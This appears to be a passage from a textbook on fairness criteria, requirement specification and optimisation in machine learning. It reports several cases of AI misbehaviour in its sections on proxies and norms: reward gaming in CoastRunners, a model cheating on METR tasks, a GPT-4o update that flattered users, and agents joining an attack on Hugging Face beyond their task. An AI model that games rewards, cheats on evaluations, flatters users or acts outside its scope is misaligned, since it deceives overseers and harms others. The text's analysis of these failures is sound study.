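The lender meets the first condition because it refuses 20 per cent of the people who would repay in each group. It fails the second because it approves 20 per cent of the people who would not repay in group A (10 of 50), but only 5 per cent in group B (4 of 80). These percentages are its false positive rates. The first condition alone is called equal opportunity. It gives people who would repay the same chance of a loan in either group.

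**Equal predictive value** means that an approval is equally likely to be right in each group:

$$\Pr(y=1\mid \hat y=1,\,g=A)=\Pr(y=1\mid \hat y=1,\,g=B)$$

The lender meets this criterion because 80 per cent of its approved applicants in each group would repay (40 of 50 in group A and 16 of 20 in group B).

**Counterfactual fairness** concerns each applicant separately. It requires that the decision would have been the same if that person had belonged to the other group:

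$$\hat y_{\,g\leftarrow A}=\hat y_{\,g\leftarrow B}\quad\text{for every applicant}$$

This requires more than changing one entry on the form. If employers pay people in group B less, an applicant from group B would also have had a higher income as a member of group A, and the comparison has to include that higher income. The lender therefore needs a causal model, which describes how some facts influence others. Kusner and Loftus note that several causal models can fit the same data, so the lender also needs experiments or expert knowledge to choose one. The table contains only totals, so it cannot be used to determine whether the lender meets this criterion.

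### Why the criteria conflict

The lender might want to equalise its false positive rates and keep everything else as it is. This is impossible. Let $p$ be the share of a group that would repay, $V$ the predictive value and $D$ the detection rate, meaning the share of people who would repay that the lender approves. In a group of $n$ applicants, the lender approves $npD$ people who would repay. They make up a share $V$ of all approvals, so it must also approve $npD(1-V)/V$ people who would not. Dividing by the $n(1-p)$ people in the group who would not repay gives

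$$\text{false positive rate}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-V}{V}\times D$$

an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses to show that the criteria conflict. With $V$ and $D$ at 80 per cent in both groups, and $p$ at 50 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B, the false positive rates have to be

$$1\times\tfrac14\times0.8=20\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac14\times\tfrac14\times0.8=5\%$$

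A better training method cannot avoid this, because the identity holds for any set of decisions. If the lender raises group B's rate to 20 per cent by approving more people who would not repay, the predictive value for that group falls to 50 per cent. If it instead lowers group A's rate to 5 per cent and keeps the predictive value at 80 per cent, it can approve only 10 of the 50 people in that group who would repay.

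*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for systems that give each person a probability. The first of its three conditions is calibration. Of the people in each group who score 70 per cent, for example, 70 per cent should turn out positive. The second condition is that people who turn out positive get the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same for people who turn out negative. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate (the share of people who turn out positive). They can hold approximately only if one of these exceptions is approximately true. The theorem also applies to human judges and loan officers.

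### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, rates criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. As Chouldechova recounts, ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely to have been rated low-risk. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

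Both were largely right about the facts. Chouldechova examined the same records, which covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. She found roughly equal predictive values when "high risk" meant a score above 4 or any higher cutoff, but unequal error rates at every cutoff. In these data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended, so COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides.

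The base rates do not explain the whole gap. Given equal predictive values and detection rates, the identity implies a false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times that for White defendants. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS also rated a larger share of Black reoffenders than White reoffenders as high-risk. Differences in criminal records do not fully explain the gap either. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and severity of the charge.

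To equalise the false positive rates while keeping the predictive values equal, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova suggests that in some cases it may be better to let the predictive values differ, since even a small difference allows a much wider range of error rates. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one criterion over another.

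Which error matters most depends on what a court does with the rating. Suppose a high-risk rating adds two years to a sentence, and the false positive rate is 40 per cent in one group and 20 per cent in another. People who would not have reoffended then serve nearly five months more on average in the first group than in the second. If a high-risk rating brings extra support instead, a false positive may help the person.

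### Wrong labels and missing examples

A model can violate one of these criteria even with perfect data if the groups have different base rates. It can also violate them because its data misrepresent one of the groups.

US health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one such program in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients whose risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

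The software did not use race. Its developer had trained it to predict patients' medical costs rather than their need for care, and at each score Black and white patients had roughly the same costs in the following year. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to poorer access to care and worse treatment by the health system. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly would therefore have been unfair, because it would have underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

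In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers also trained three new models on the same records, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0 per cent when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of chronic illnesses that flared up. Each model predicted the other two models' outcomes reasonably well, so developers who tested only accuracy would have had little warning that the choice of label mattered so much.

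Doctors made the final decision for many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, according to Becker's Hospital Review. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that this reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* puts the reduction at 84 per cent, with missed chronic conditions falling from nearly 50,000 to 8,000. These figures describe the new predictions, and the effect on patients' care may have differed.

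A system can also make more mistakes about a group because its training data contain few examples of that group. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but 20.8 to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women.

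The test could not establish the cause because the companies had not published their training data. Kusner and Loftus think that developers of software that detects Black people's faces poorly probably trained it mostly on White faces. Errors on a small group also have little effect on the average error that training minimises. Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions of the three programs for a paper published in 2019. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by about 18 to 30 percentage points, but programs from two companies outside the first study misclassified 22.5 and 31.4 per cent of these women.

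### Removed attributes and past decisions

Removing race or sex from the data, many people's first idea for preventing bias, does not always work. The health software did this and was still biased. Other entries, such as a name, a postcode or a gap in employment, may reveal a good deal about the group someone belongs to. Kusner and Loftus give the example of a parole model that ignores ethnic origin but can still reproduce bias in past policing because it uses the number of previous offences. Removing every such entry might leave almost nothing to predict with. A lender that deletes race or sex from its data also cannot check whether it meets any of the first three criteria.

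*MortarBench* (2026), a test of language models that process mortgage applications, found that the sender's name strongly affected whether models classified a bank transfer as foreign. It inserted transfers into applicants' statements and changed only the sender's name. Seven models classified 15.7 per cent of transfers from people with English names as foreign, and did so far more often for other names. With invented company names, the average gap between English and other languages was 64.9 percentage points. A foreign-language name may be weak evidence about where money came from, but many domestic businesses have one.

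A model trained on past decisions can also learn the prejudice behind them. If a company trains a model on a prejudiced manager's scores for applicants, the model learns to predict the manager's opinion. The company may still record high accuracy, because the test labels come from the same manager. Lenders have another problem, because they never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid.

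The COMPAS data have this weakness too. They record whether the authorities caught someone again, but a court wants to know whether that person reoffended. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, the police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, the difference between 51 and 39 per cent and the measured error rates may both partly reflect policing.

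### How a fairness constraint can raise accuracy

A constraint usually lowers accuracy, because it rules out models that training could have chosen. But if the data are biased, the model that is most accurate on them may not be the most accurate in reality. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that a fairness constraint can then improve accuracy in reality.

In an invented example based on their model, two-thirds of the applicants with a good CV in each group would do well in the job. A company has records of 900 such applicants from group A, of whom 600 would do well and 300 would not. Group B originally had 450, of whom 300 would do well and 150 would not, but two-thirds of the 300 are missing from the records. That leaves records of 100 who would do well and 150 who would not.

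Ordinary training can now reduce its errors on group B from 150 to 100 by rejecting everyone in it. In reality, this rejects 300 good applicants to avoid 150 bad ones. If the company also requires equal opportunity, the model must accept the same share of good applicants from each group. A model that rejects everyone in group B must then reject everyone in group A too, which removes 50 errors in group B but adds 300 in group A. The model with the fewest errors on the biased records therefore accepts applicants with good CVs from both groups, which is also the most accurate rule in reality.

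The company can check this constraint on its faulty records because good applicants went missing at random, which leaves the share of them with good CVs unchanged. Equal opportunity also works if past managers wrongly labelled some good applicants in group B as bad. Requiring both error rates to be equal doesn't work in that case, because accepting the mislabelled applicants counts as an error. Requiring equal selection rates fails when good applicants are missing, because the records then contain too few people in group B whom the model should accept.

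The theorem has strict conditions:

- Both groups have the same true share of good applicants, and the best possible rule is wrong equally often in each.
- Omissions and false labels affect people in group B at random, apart from their true outcome.
- The data are unlimited.
- Group A is large enough to outweigh the errors in the records of group B. For any amount of bias of these kinds, it is enough that group B makes up at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong for fewer than a quarter of people.

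A company cannot confirm the first two conditions from records it already distrusts. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but they cite evidence that groups commit some offences at similar rates but are arrested for them at very different rates. In such cases, evidence from outside the company's records supports the condition that base rates are equal.

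### Language models in hiring, lending and medicine

An employer can ask a language model to judge applicants without first training it on the employer's own decisions. Researchers test for bias by giving models identical applications under different names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates, one with a distinctively Black name and the other with a distinctively White name, and asked whether to invite them to a phone interview.

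GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose White names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names. A field experiment with 108 large US employers had found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. Of the 13 later models, four had no clear gap and nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points. Two of those nine results were no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing many models. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, whereas most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no clear gap for race or sex. Gao and colleagues think that changes in how developers train models after the initial stage explain the reversal, but they tested only one model from 2023, so the evidence for a general trend is weak.

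A second audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found no significant bias in five current models. It used 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the models rated applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5, and shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points. When models ranked four candidates, those listed first gained 0.11 positions, an effect at least comparable to that of race or sex.

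The null result for rankings is most informative in hiring, where the data rule out a penalty of 0.067 positions, the largest reported in an earlier study. The tests on lending and emergency medicine were not sensitive enough to rule out a penalty of that size. Both audits included Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by 1.04 percentage points in the first. The second audit found no clear gap across its five models combined, but any one of them could still have a gap that large. A gap of one percentage point is small for a single applicant, but it amounts to 1,000 decisions in every 100,000.

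The results also depend on the wording of the task. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that some models favoured non-White candidates when a job advert used inclusive language, and that adverts stressing cultural fit disadvantaged non-White candidates. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) asked older models with published weights to set mortgage rates and stated the borrower's race directly. With a short prompt, the rates differed by race in 51 per cent of cases. The differences were generally smaller when the models received fuller financial information.

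One of the largest reported effects comes from medicine. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar and others, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different descriptions of the patient. For some patients described as LGBTQIA+, the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that bias varied with the model and the clinical task. One of the models, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication. A model that passes a hiring audit may therefore still be biased in a clinic.

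### Whether models only reflect the world

A common objection is that a learned model only reflects the world. If groups repay loans or reoffend at different rates, an accurate model will reproduce the difference, and the remedy has to come from society. This is partly right, because no training method can remove the conflict between fairness criteria when base rates really differ.

The health software accurately reflected spending, but the hospital wanted to know about illness. In Blum and Stangl's setting, ordinary training reproduces the errors in the records, which makes the model less accurate about real people. Most of the later language models that Gao and colleagues tested had the opposite bias to human recruiters, so language models do not simply reproduce what recruiters do. Decisions can also affect the data that later models learn from. A patient whom the hospital passes over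 gets less care and may cost less the next year, which makes the patient look healthier than they are.

But some differences in outcome are justified. Kleinberg and colleagues write that equal selection rates are often neither feasible nor desirable. Medical conditions, for example, can be much more common in one group than in another. Kusner and Loftus mention arrests for violent crime, which men commit much more often than women. In the hospital study, Black patients made up about 12 per cent of the sample but 26.7 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was chronic illness. Equal selection rates would have cut their share of that group by more than half and given their places to healthier people.

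A difference that is real but has an unjust cause is harder to judge. Kusner and Loftus describe people with disabilities who are less able to repay a loan because employers discriminated against them. A lender that refuses them may be right about the risk, and a loan they cannot repay could leave them worse off. The refusals satisfy equal opportunity, which compares only people who would repay, but they violate counterfactual fairness if the lender's causal model includes the employers' discrimination.

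## Turning a requirement into something a learner can measure

A lender that has chosen a fairness criterion can usually compute it by counting decisions. Many other requirements begin as sentences, such as "detect pedestrians reliably". A training procedure needs a number calculated from data, so somebody has to turn the sentence into a measurement, and every choice they make in doing so leaves out part of the requirement.

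### Specifying a pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. The first requirement it lists is that the car must brake if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian. The learned part of the system processes camera images when the radar reports an object less than four seconds away. At the top speed of 70 km/h, the car covers about 78 metres in that time. The table shows how the developers made this requirement measurable.

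| Choice | SMIRK's answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Which people | Anyone upright, whatever their size or appearance | People sitting or lying on the road |
| Which conditions | At most one pedestrian, on a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic | Darkness, bad weather, crowds and cities |
| Which errors | Missed pedestrians and false alarms | How much harm each error would do |
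| Which threshold | At most 7 per cent of pedestrians missed within 50 metres | Whether the remaining risk is tolerable |
| Which sample | Simulated images | Anything the simulator does not reproduce |

The first answer includes children, but a single error rate for all pedestrians does not protect them. If children make up 5 per cent of the pedestrians in a test, a model can miss every child and 2 per cent of the adults, yet miss only 6.9 per cent overall. In their driving simulator, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026, *From Failure to Alignment*) found that a detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes, while its results for adults were more stable. A developer who wants to protect children therefore needs a separate limit on the error rate for children.

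Restricting the conditions under which a requirement applies makes it easier to meet. The Tempe crash happened in the evening, so SMIRK's requirements would not have covered it. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) proposes stating the conditions in every performance requirement, so that developers can test each range of conditions separately. The car must also detect when it has left those conditions. The National Academies warn that the car may rely on another learned component to do this, which will also make mistakes.

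The two kinds of error also differ in ways that an accuracy figure doesn't show. SMIRK's developers rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but one that the driver can still prevent by braking. Needless emergency braking can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), which SMIRK's developers followed, gives a simpler example. Mistaking a 40 mph sign for a 30 mph sign matters less than mistaking it for a 70 mph sign, but an accuracy figure counts each as one error.

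SMIRK also has to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93 per cent accuracy. The developers took this figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked it in a feasibility study and in system tests. These checks show that SMIRK can reach 93 per cent, but not that 93 per cent is safe enough. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) instead starts with a safety analysis of the whole system and derives from it what the learned component has to achieve. Its example is a sign detector that confirms a sign only after detecting it in enough images.

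The same reasoning works for another of SMIRK's requirements, which concerns sequences of five consecutive images. In 99 per cent of sequences, the system may miss a pedestrian in at most one image. If it misses a pedestrian in each image with probability $q$, independently of the others, the probability of missing more than one is

$$1-(1-q)^5-5q(1-q)^4$$

For $q=0.07$ this is about 4.2 per cent, over four times the permitted share. To meet the requirement, the model could miss at most about 3.3 per cent of pedestrians per image.

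Misses are not independent in practice, because consecutive images look almost the same. Of two models with a 7 per cent miss rate, one might miss everybody in an occasional image, which delays detection by a tenth of a second, while the other might never detect one person in 14. The requirement about sequences helps to tell them apart, but still allows the system to miss somebody throughout 1 per cent of sequences.

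The measured error rate also depends on the size of the sample and on its labels. Bennaceur and colleagues ran their first fog test five times for each type of pedestrian. A car that avoids a collision in all five runs could still have a true collision rate as high as 45 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. On labels, the AMLAS guidance cites a study in which a model for eye scans made 30 per cent fewer errors when three specialists settled the correct diagnosis by resolving their disagreements case by case rather than by majority vote.

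Once developers can measure a failure, they can compare remedies. Bennaceur and colleagues trained their detector further on 1,000 examples of children, which reduced collisions in the failing scenarios from 100 per cent to zero in normal weather. Training on 50 examples hardly helped. Without retraining, a rule that braked gently at 30 per cent detector confidence and fully above 85 per cent reduced collisions with children to 2 in 25 runs. A larger model was more accurate, but the car braked too late at short distances. The researchers attribute this to the extra 1.6 milliseconds the model needed per image, but a car at 70 km/h travels only about three centimetres in that time, so the late braking probably had another cause.

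They also rewrote the requirements, adding limits on visibility and making the promised braking depend on the detector's confidence. Such changes can correct a requirement that nobody could meet, but they can also make a failing system compliant without making anyone safer, for example if the new text excludes fog but the car still drives in it.

### Training data as the specification

Conventional software has a written specification. A program that sorts a list must return the same items in ascending order, and anyone can check an output against that sentence. Engineers summarise the logic as

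$$D,\,S\models R$$

If the assumptions $D$ about the world are true and the software meets its specification $S$, then the requirement $R$ holds. Developers can examine each part separately. When something goes wrong, they can check whether the program broke its specification, the specification was wrong, or the world differed from their assumptions.

Nobody can write most of $S$ for a learned component. The National Academies ask how one would specify that there is a car in an image. The training examples have to serve as the specification instead, and they leave gaps because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. For inputs between the examples, the safety case depends on the assumption that similar inputs get similar answers, which adversarial examples show can fail.

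The AMLAS guidance notes that developers find it appealing to leave requirements implicit in the data because they then don't have to define what a pedestrian is. But they still have to show that the system controls the risk of accidents, which are rare in the data.

The National Academies propose specifying data as carefully as engineers specify ordinary software. Designers divide the operating conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or joining a motorway. For each scenario and learned component, they state how much data they need and how it must vary. They train on a first batch, plot accuracy against the amount of data, and use the curve to set a target and estimate how many more examples they need. A separate team writes its own data requirements for testing and measures performance in each scenario. Designers can then set stricter error limits for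 dangerous scenarios, and good results in common scenarios cannot offset errors in dangerous ones.

Giunchiglia and colleagues describe the usual process as data curation, model creation, training, testing and deployment, with no step for requirements. In their "pyramid" process, developers write the requirements first, in formal logic where possible, and use them at every later step. For example, annotation software can restrict annotators to labels that comply with the requirements. If a test produces an unexpected result, the developers first check whether the requirement was suitable, then whether the data represent the problem.

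Formal logic suits the rule that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, because the rule concerns labels that already exist. Logic doesn't help define which images show a traffic light, so developers need examples for that. The two processes therefore fit together fairly well, but both are proposals, and neither comes with a trial comparing it with ordinary development. The National Academies add that developers still lack good tools for specifying data. Developers also cannot check before deployment whether their data vary in all the ways that will matter.

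### What the EU's AI Act leaves open

Laws often state a requirement without a number. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment and credit assessment, to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and their security measures must, where appropriate, address poisoning and adversarial examples. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page sets no thresholds. Providers, the companies that put systems on the market, must declare accuracy levels and the metrics used. A lender's supplier could declare that its model is 85 per cent accurate, but Article 15 alone would not settle whether that is enough.

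These duties do not apply yet because an amendment postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The law firm CMS gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. CMS names delayed technical standards as one reason for the postponement.

Those standards are meant to turn the law into technical specifications. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asked the standards bodies CEN and Cenelec for standards with "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, by 31 August 2025. In January 2026, CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that several would be ready only by April 2027. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German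 standards body DIN, lists 4 August 2026 as the start of DIN's projects on accuracy and robustness.

Even the finished standards may contain few thresholds. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, says it may be impossible to prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. It says standards should instead guide providers in choosing them and require providers to show that their choices are appropriate. The draft accuracy standard applies to all sectors, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so it is unlikely to set a threshold specifically for loans.

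This flexibility makes sense because tolerable risk depends on how the system is used. But it leaves much of the decision to the company selling the system, and that company saves money if the threshold is easy to meet. How well this works will depend on how strictly the standards require companies to justify their choices.

### How optimisation exploits a proxy

When developers cannot measure a requirement directly, they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that correlates with it. The hospital software used medical costs as a proxy for illness. Training favours any change that raises the proxy, including changes that don't help meet the requirement.

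Some of this happens even if nothing in the system seeks out flaws in the proxy. A developer might test 1,000 versions of a system and keep the one with the highest score. Each score is the version's true quality plus an error, and the two vary independently, each following a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the winner scores about 4.6 but has a true quality of only about 2.3, because half of the variation in scores comes from error. With ten versions, the winner would score about 2.2 and have a true quality of about 1.1. Testing 1,000 versions instead of ten finds a better system, but it also doubles the gap between the winner's score and its true quality.

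The problem is worse when the highest scores come from behaviour that defeats the purpose. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Its reward was the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the route rather than by finishing. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them. Its boat caught fire and crashed into others, but the agent scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players.

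The same difficulty affects tests of much more capable systems. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks, and the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how METR scored the cheating.

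A model that cheats on a task may be unable to do it honestly, or may just find cheating easier. Counting every run with cheating as a failure could therefore understate the model's ability, but counting those runs as successes rewards the wrong behaviour. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

### Written principles, human ratings and model graders

Developers of language models have to measure requirements such as honesty and respect for privacy, and they usually start by writing down principles. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution, which describe in ordinary language how their models should behave. Such a document is already a proxy for what people want, because its principles can conflict and its writers cannot foresee every situation.

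To turn such principles into a number, developers can ask people to compare two answers, $a$ and $b$, and choose the better one. They then train a reward model, a second network that gives every answer a score $r$, to predict these choices. A common formula is

$$\Pr(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

If $a$ scores one point more than $b$, the predicted chance that a person prefers $a$ is 73 per cent. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores.

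Human ratings are a proxy because raters disagree and reward what they notice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that its raters agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. A rater who doesn't check the facts may prefer a confident false answer to an admission of ignorance. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter its users. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery.

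Another language model can do the grading. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a model is given a written principle and picks which of two answers fits it better, and these choices train the reward model. This is cheaper than human rating and makes it easy to apply one principle to many answers. But the score then measures how the grader applies the principle, and if the grader fails to detect a certain kind of dishonesty, the model in training may learn to produce it.

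Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when developers push such a score too far, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large reward model stood in for human judgement, and smaller ones learned to imitate it. The researchers then generated many answers and kept the one that a small model scored highest. Let $d$ measure how far this selection moves the answers away from the original model's. The gain in the large model's score roughly followed

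$$d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

with positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It rises until $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, although the small model's score keeps rising. A developer who sees only the small model's score would miss the turning point.

### Whether models can learn norms as people do

Children learn not to be rude without a definition of rudeness, and they can apply the norm in new situations. Language models learn from vast amounts of text about how people behave, so they may not need formal definitions either. For example, a model can often apply a plain instruction such as "don't reveal anyone's home address" to a new conversation, which a list of forbidden phrases could not do.

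*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 16 models from six developers followed more than 100 statements from the developers' own guidelines. It used each developer's models as judges and found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent. The test is lenient in one respect, because a model may share blind spots with a judge from the same company. But the judges can also be wrong, so some reported breaches may not be real.

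*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve leading models on situations that force a choice between two legitimate principles. The models differed significantly in more than 70,000 cases, and the researchers traced some of the differences to contradictions and ambiguities in the specifications. Because the researchers looked for difficult cases, the number does not show how often models disagree in everyday use. People would probably disagree about many of these cases too.

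The comparison with people also leaves out how societies deal with those who learn a norm badly. Other people object, employers dismiss them and courts punish them. A model's misunderstanding can affect thousands of copies at once, like the defect in Waymo's cars. A hospital or a regulator needs to know how often a system breaks a norm, so someone still has to define a breach and count the breaches.

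Agents can also break a norm they know. Some agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after recognising that it was outside their task, so a more precise definition of scope would probably not have stopped them.

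## Adding a requirement to the training objective as a penalty

Once a developer can measure what a requirement limits, the easiest way to bring it into training is to add the measurement to the objective. Let $F(\theta)$ be the average training loss and $G(\theta)$ the measured quantity, such as the difference between two groups' refusal rates, so that the requirement is $G(\theta)\le c$. The developer chooses a weight $w$, keeps it fixed throughout training, and solves

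$$\min_\theta \; F(\theta)+w\,G(\theta)$$

This is fixed weighted-sum penalisation. An example is subtracting a set amount from a driving agent's reward for every crash. The limit $c$ does not appear in the formula. Replacing $G$ with $G-c$ would lower every model's total by the same amount, $wc$, so the same model would still have the lowest total. The weight $w$ determines only how much extra loss is worth accepting to reduce $G$ by one unit.

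In *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, Korshunova describes such sums as the standard approach in machine learning. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue against using them for requirements but also explain their appeal. Ordinary training software can minimise the sum by gradient descent, the method works for any quantity whose slopes the computer can calculate, and each step takes little more computation than usual. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), developers rarely train networks with methods designed for constraints, because constrained problems of that size are much harder to solve.

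### When the right weight gives the right answer

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, as with a bowl. If $F$ and $G$ are both convex, under mild conditions the solution of the constrained problem also minimises the weighted sum for some weight.

Suppose the task is to minimise $(x-2)^2$ subject to $x\le 1$. The answer is $x=1$. The weighted sum $(x-2)^2+wx$ is smallest at $x=2-w/2$, so a weight of 2 gives the right answer. A weight of 1 gives $x=1.5$, which breaks the limit, and a weight of 3 gives $x=0.5$, which is further below 2 than the limit requires.

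The right weight is the Lagrange multiplier of the constrained problem, which equals the rate at which the loss would fall if the developer relaxed the limit. Moving the limit from 1 to 1.01 lowers the loss from 1 to about 0.98, a rate of 2 per unit. Developers seldom know this rate before solving the constrained problem. The rate also changes with the limit, so a limit of 0.5 would require a weight of 3.

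### A problem that no weight solves

Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so there may be no right weight for the penalty. Ramirez and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Degrave and Korshunova. The task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x\le 0.5$. As $x$ grows, $\cos x$ falls and $\sin x$ rises, so the best choice is the largest $x$ within the limit, $x=\pi/6$, where $\cos x$ is about 0.87.

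The penalised version minimises $\cos x+w\sin x$. The table gives this total at three values of $x$.

| Weight | Total at $x=0$ | Total at $x=\pi/6$ | Total at $x=\pi/2$ | Where the total is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.5 | $\pi/2$ |
| 0.58 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.58 | $\pi/2$ |
| 1 | 1 | 1.37 | 1 | 0 and $\pi/2$ |
| 2 | 1 | 1.87 | 2 | 0 |

Every weight below 1 gives $x=\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1, twice the limit. Every weight above 1 gives $x=0$, where $\sin x$ is zero but $\cos x$ is as large as it can be. Setting the weight to the Lagrange multiplier, about 0.58, does not help either. The slopes of the two terms then cancel at $\pi/6$, but the total there is at its maximum instead of its minimum.

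The reason is the shape of the trade-off between the two quantities. Plotting $\sin x$ horizontally and $\cos x$ vertically gives a quarter circle from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$. Both quantities should be small, so the ideal point is $(0,0)$, but the curve bulges away from it. Points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weight. Minimising the total means sliding this line towards $(0,0)$ as far as it can go while still touching the curve. Here the last point of contact is always at one of the curve's two ends, whatever the slope. On a curve that bulges towards $(0,0)$, as in a convex problem, the last contact can be anywhere, and changing the slope moves it gradually along the curve.

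The same thing can happen when a lender chooses between three finished models. Suppose the first has an error rate of 10 per cent and a gap between groups of 8 points, the second has 13 per cent and 4 points, and the third has 14 per cent and no gap. If the limit is 4 points, the second model is the best choice. With a weight of $w$ on the gap, the totals are $10+8w$, $13+4w$ and $14$. The second total is lower than the first only if $w$ is above 0.75, and lower than the third only if $w$ is below 0.25, so no weight makes the second model's total the lowest. *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026) calls the solutions that a weighted sum can reach "supported", and notes that a weighted sum can miss the others, especially when the options are separate or the trade-off is not convex.

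Ramirez and colleagues point out that a developer can check for a bulge only by finding the curve's shape near the limit, which means solving the constrained problem. For the same reason, their example proves that penalties can fail in this way but does not show how often they do in real networks.

### Finding a weight by trial and error

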